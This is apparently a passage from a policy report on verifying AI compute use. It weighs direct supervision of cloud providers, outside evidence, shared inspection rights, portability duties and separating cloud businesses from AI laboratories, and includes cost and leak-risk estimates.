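The main drawback of incident reporting is unnecessary reports. A French Banking Federation official told Alliancy that 30 to 40% of reported incidents should never have been reported. Banks want lighter duties, so this figure may be high. But they also have to meet deadlines of 4, 24 and 72 hours under overlapping laws that classify the same incident differently. Rules on compute could easily create the same problem if chip sellers, cloud providers and developers each counted H100-equivalents differently.

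A customer usually learns how much compute it used from the provider's invoice, so the customer's figure isn't an independent check on the provider's. Records from chip sellers and electricity companies can't show how Google divides its chips among its own teams. Outside evidence is therefore much better for establishing how many chips a company has than who uses them.

### Inspection rights for states without large providers

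A country with no large provider usually depends on another government, or on the companies, for information about compute. An agreement could let it take part in inspections instead.

DORA does something like this through joint teams from the EU authorities and national regulators, which examine each supplier. When choosing staff, the lead authority should consider how many financial firms depend on the supplier, how heavily they depend on it, and where they are, according to the 2025 rules reproduced by Springlex (2025). A country whose banks rely heavily on Amazon's cloud therefore has a claim to a place on the team that examines Amazon, wherever the data centers are. An agreement on AI could likewise assign places based on who uses the compute or who would suffer if the agreement failed.

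If governments shared oversight, a small state would no longer have to take a powerful government's word for what inspectors found, and it could offer its support for the agreement in return for a real role. Oversight would also be more resilient, because no government could suppress a finding alone.

Cooperation between regulators is easier within the EU because its members share a legal system and a court that can settle disputes. Cooperation with countries outside the EU is looser. In January 2026, EU authorities signed a memorandum with British regulators on supervising critical suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Such memoranda normally depend on the goodwill of those who sign them.

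Countries may not use an inspection right even when it is binding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but none had done so by 2025. A small country that suspects a powerful one has to weigh the evidence it might get against the trade or military support it might lose. Routine inspections by mixed teams avoid this problem because no country has to accuse another.

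Governments that host the chips will object that foreign inspectors may be collecting secrets for their own companies or armies. One answer is to share conclusions more widely than the underlying files. The European Central Bank, for example, plans to tell banks about risks that DORA's supervisors identify in their recommendations to suppliers. Similarly, every member of a compute agreement could receive chip counts and a finding of compliance or violation, while only a few inspectors see the details. The other members would then have to trust those inspectors.

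### Portability and interoperability duties

Portability is a customer's ability to move its data and software to another provider, and interoperability is the ability of two providers' services to work together. Tyagi explains that the EU's Data Act has a chapter on each. Since September 2025 a customer has been able to leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for small cloud providers, along with model contract terms.

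These duties make customers less dependent on their provider. If a customer can leave within three months, the provider's threat to withdraw is weaker, and so is its claim that a penalty would ruin its customers. This also makes the regulator's own threats more credible.

It is too early to measure the law's effects because its ban on switching fees starts only in January 2027. Some companies already use several clouds voluntarily. Form3, a British payments firm, does so to keep payments running if one cloud fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). Banks that use Form3 depend less on any one cloud, but they depend more on Form3, which is itself one of Britain's nine critical suppliers.

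Running on several clouds also costs more. To survive the loss of one cloud out of n, a service needs n ÷ (n − 1) times its normal capacity:

| Clouds in use | Capacity needed | Extra yearly cost for a service that needs 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200% | $175 million |
| 3 | 150% | $88 million |
| 5 | 125% | $44 million |

The costs are based on $2 an hour per chip and exclude the work of keeping the software running everywhere. A payments firm may find this worthwhile because ordinary servers are a small part of its costs, but an AI developer probably won't, because compute is often its largest expense.

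These duties help large AI developers much less while chips are scarce, because no law can ensure that another provider has 100,000 linked chips to spare.

Common standards could still help monitoring. If every provider recorded compute in the same format, a customer that switched providers in the middle of a training run could bring a signed record of the operations performed so far. The second provider would add its own total, so the customer could no longer stay under a threshold by switching. This would require a rule that providers see the record before renting out a large cluster, and customers would object to showing one supplier how much they had bought from another.

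### Separating cloud businesses from AI development

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI supply most of the compute their own AI laboratories use, so they would be monitoring themselves. The three main ways to deal with this range from mild to drastic.

A government could bar companies from monitoring their own AI teams and require an outside monitor with access to the clusters those teams use. At the end of 2025, this rule would have covered about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the three companies, or 16% of the world's total. Congress set a precedent in 2002, after the Enron scandal, when it barred American accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. This did not require breaking up any company, although audited companies still pay their auditors.

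A government could also make the laboratory a separate company that rents its chips under a written contract. Invoices would then show exactly how much compute DeepMind uses, which outsiders can now only estimate. The British telecoms company BT is a discouraging example, though. In 2005 it agreed to run its network business, Openreach, as a separate division that treated BT's rivals equally. In 2016 the regulator Ofcom concluded that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions, and the next year BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company, which BT still owns. A contract between two companies in the same group creates records, but both companies still answer to the same shareholders.

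The most drastic option is to make the company sell either its cloud business or its AI laboratory, as the AI Now Institute has proposed. Courts are reluctant to order such sales. In September 2025, for example, an American judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

Separating DeepMind from Google would have drawbacks. Google can move chips between search, cloud customers and DeepMind as demand changes. A separate DeepMind would need its own spare chips or would sometimes have to wait for them. It would also have to raise billions of dollars from investors, who might press it to release models sooner.

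Even selling the cloud business outright might not make it a strict monitor, because the laboratory would still be one of its largest customers. The outside monitor is cheaper and deals more directly with the problem, which is the lack of a second set of records. The main difficulty would be finding qualified staff with no ties to the owner.

### Where the designs conflict

| Design | Coverage | Resilience | Dependence | Bargaining power |
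|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | High with a short list, if the law covers what customers compute | Better security at providers | Little change | Regulators gain somewhat |
| Different evidence | Catches more false declarations | Much better | Regulators rely less on providers' records | Regulators gain, because they can test claims |
| Shared inspection rights | May bring in more countries | Better, since no single government holds the evidence | Small states rely less on the providers' home governments | Small states gain |
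| Portability | May fall as compute spreads out | Better for customers who can afford it | Falls, except where chips are scarce | Customers and regulators gain |
| Separation | Adds records on in-house laboratories | Little change | Little change | Regulators gain if the new firms stay independent |

Portability can make direct supervision more expensive. Suppose five providers each hold 14% of the world's compute, and a regulator audits all five to cover 70%. If easier switching then moves a fifth of their compute to 28 smaller firms with 0.5% each, the regulator has to audit 33 firms to keep the same coverage. At $2 million a year per audit, whatever the firm's size, the cost rises from $10 million to $66 million. Governments could afford that, since the compute that moved would be worth over $80 billion at 2025 prices. Finding qualified staff for 28 more audits would be much harder, given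 that Orange's audit took more than a year.

A government could exempt the small firms instead and accept 56% coverage. That may be good enough for reporting by the largest developers, but it would add to a gap that is already too wide for a ban on large training runs.

Adding inspectors raises the risk of leaks. If each person with access to a provider's secrets has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, a leak would occur in about 2% of years with 20 people and about 18% with 200. Providers could fairly object to a shared inspection system that gave every member state a full copy of their files.

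Copies of a shared registry raise the same difficulty. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance a year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. With three full copies, there is a one in a million chance of losing all of them in a year, but about a 3% chance that someone steals at least one. Cryptographers have a better method, which is to encrypt the registry, keep the encrypted file in many places, and split the key into three parts so that any two can open it. A thief would need two parts, and the governments would lose access only if two parts disappeared. If each part faces the same 1% risks, either event has about a 0.03% chance of happening in a year.

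The governments would have to choose the three holders carefully. If two of them were close allies, they could read everything without the third.
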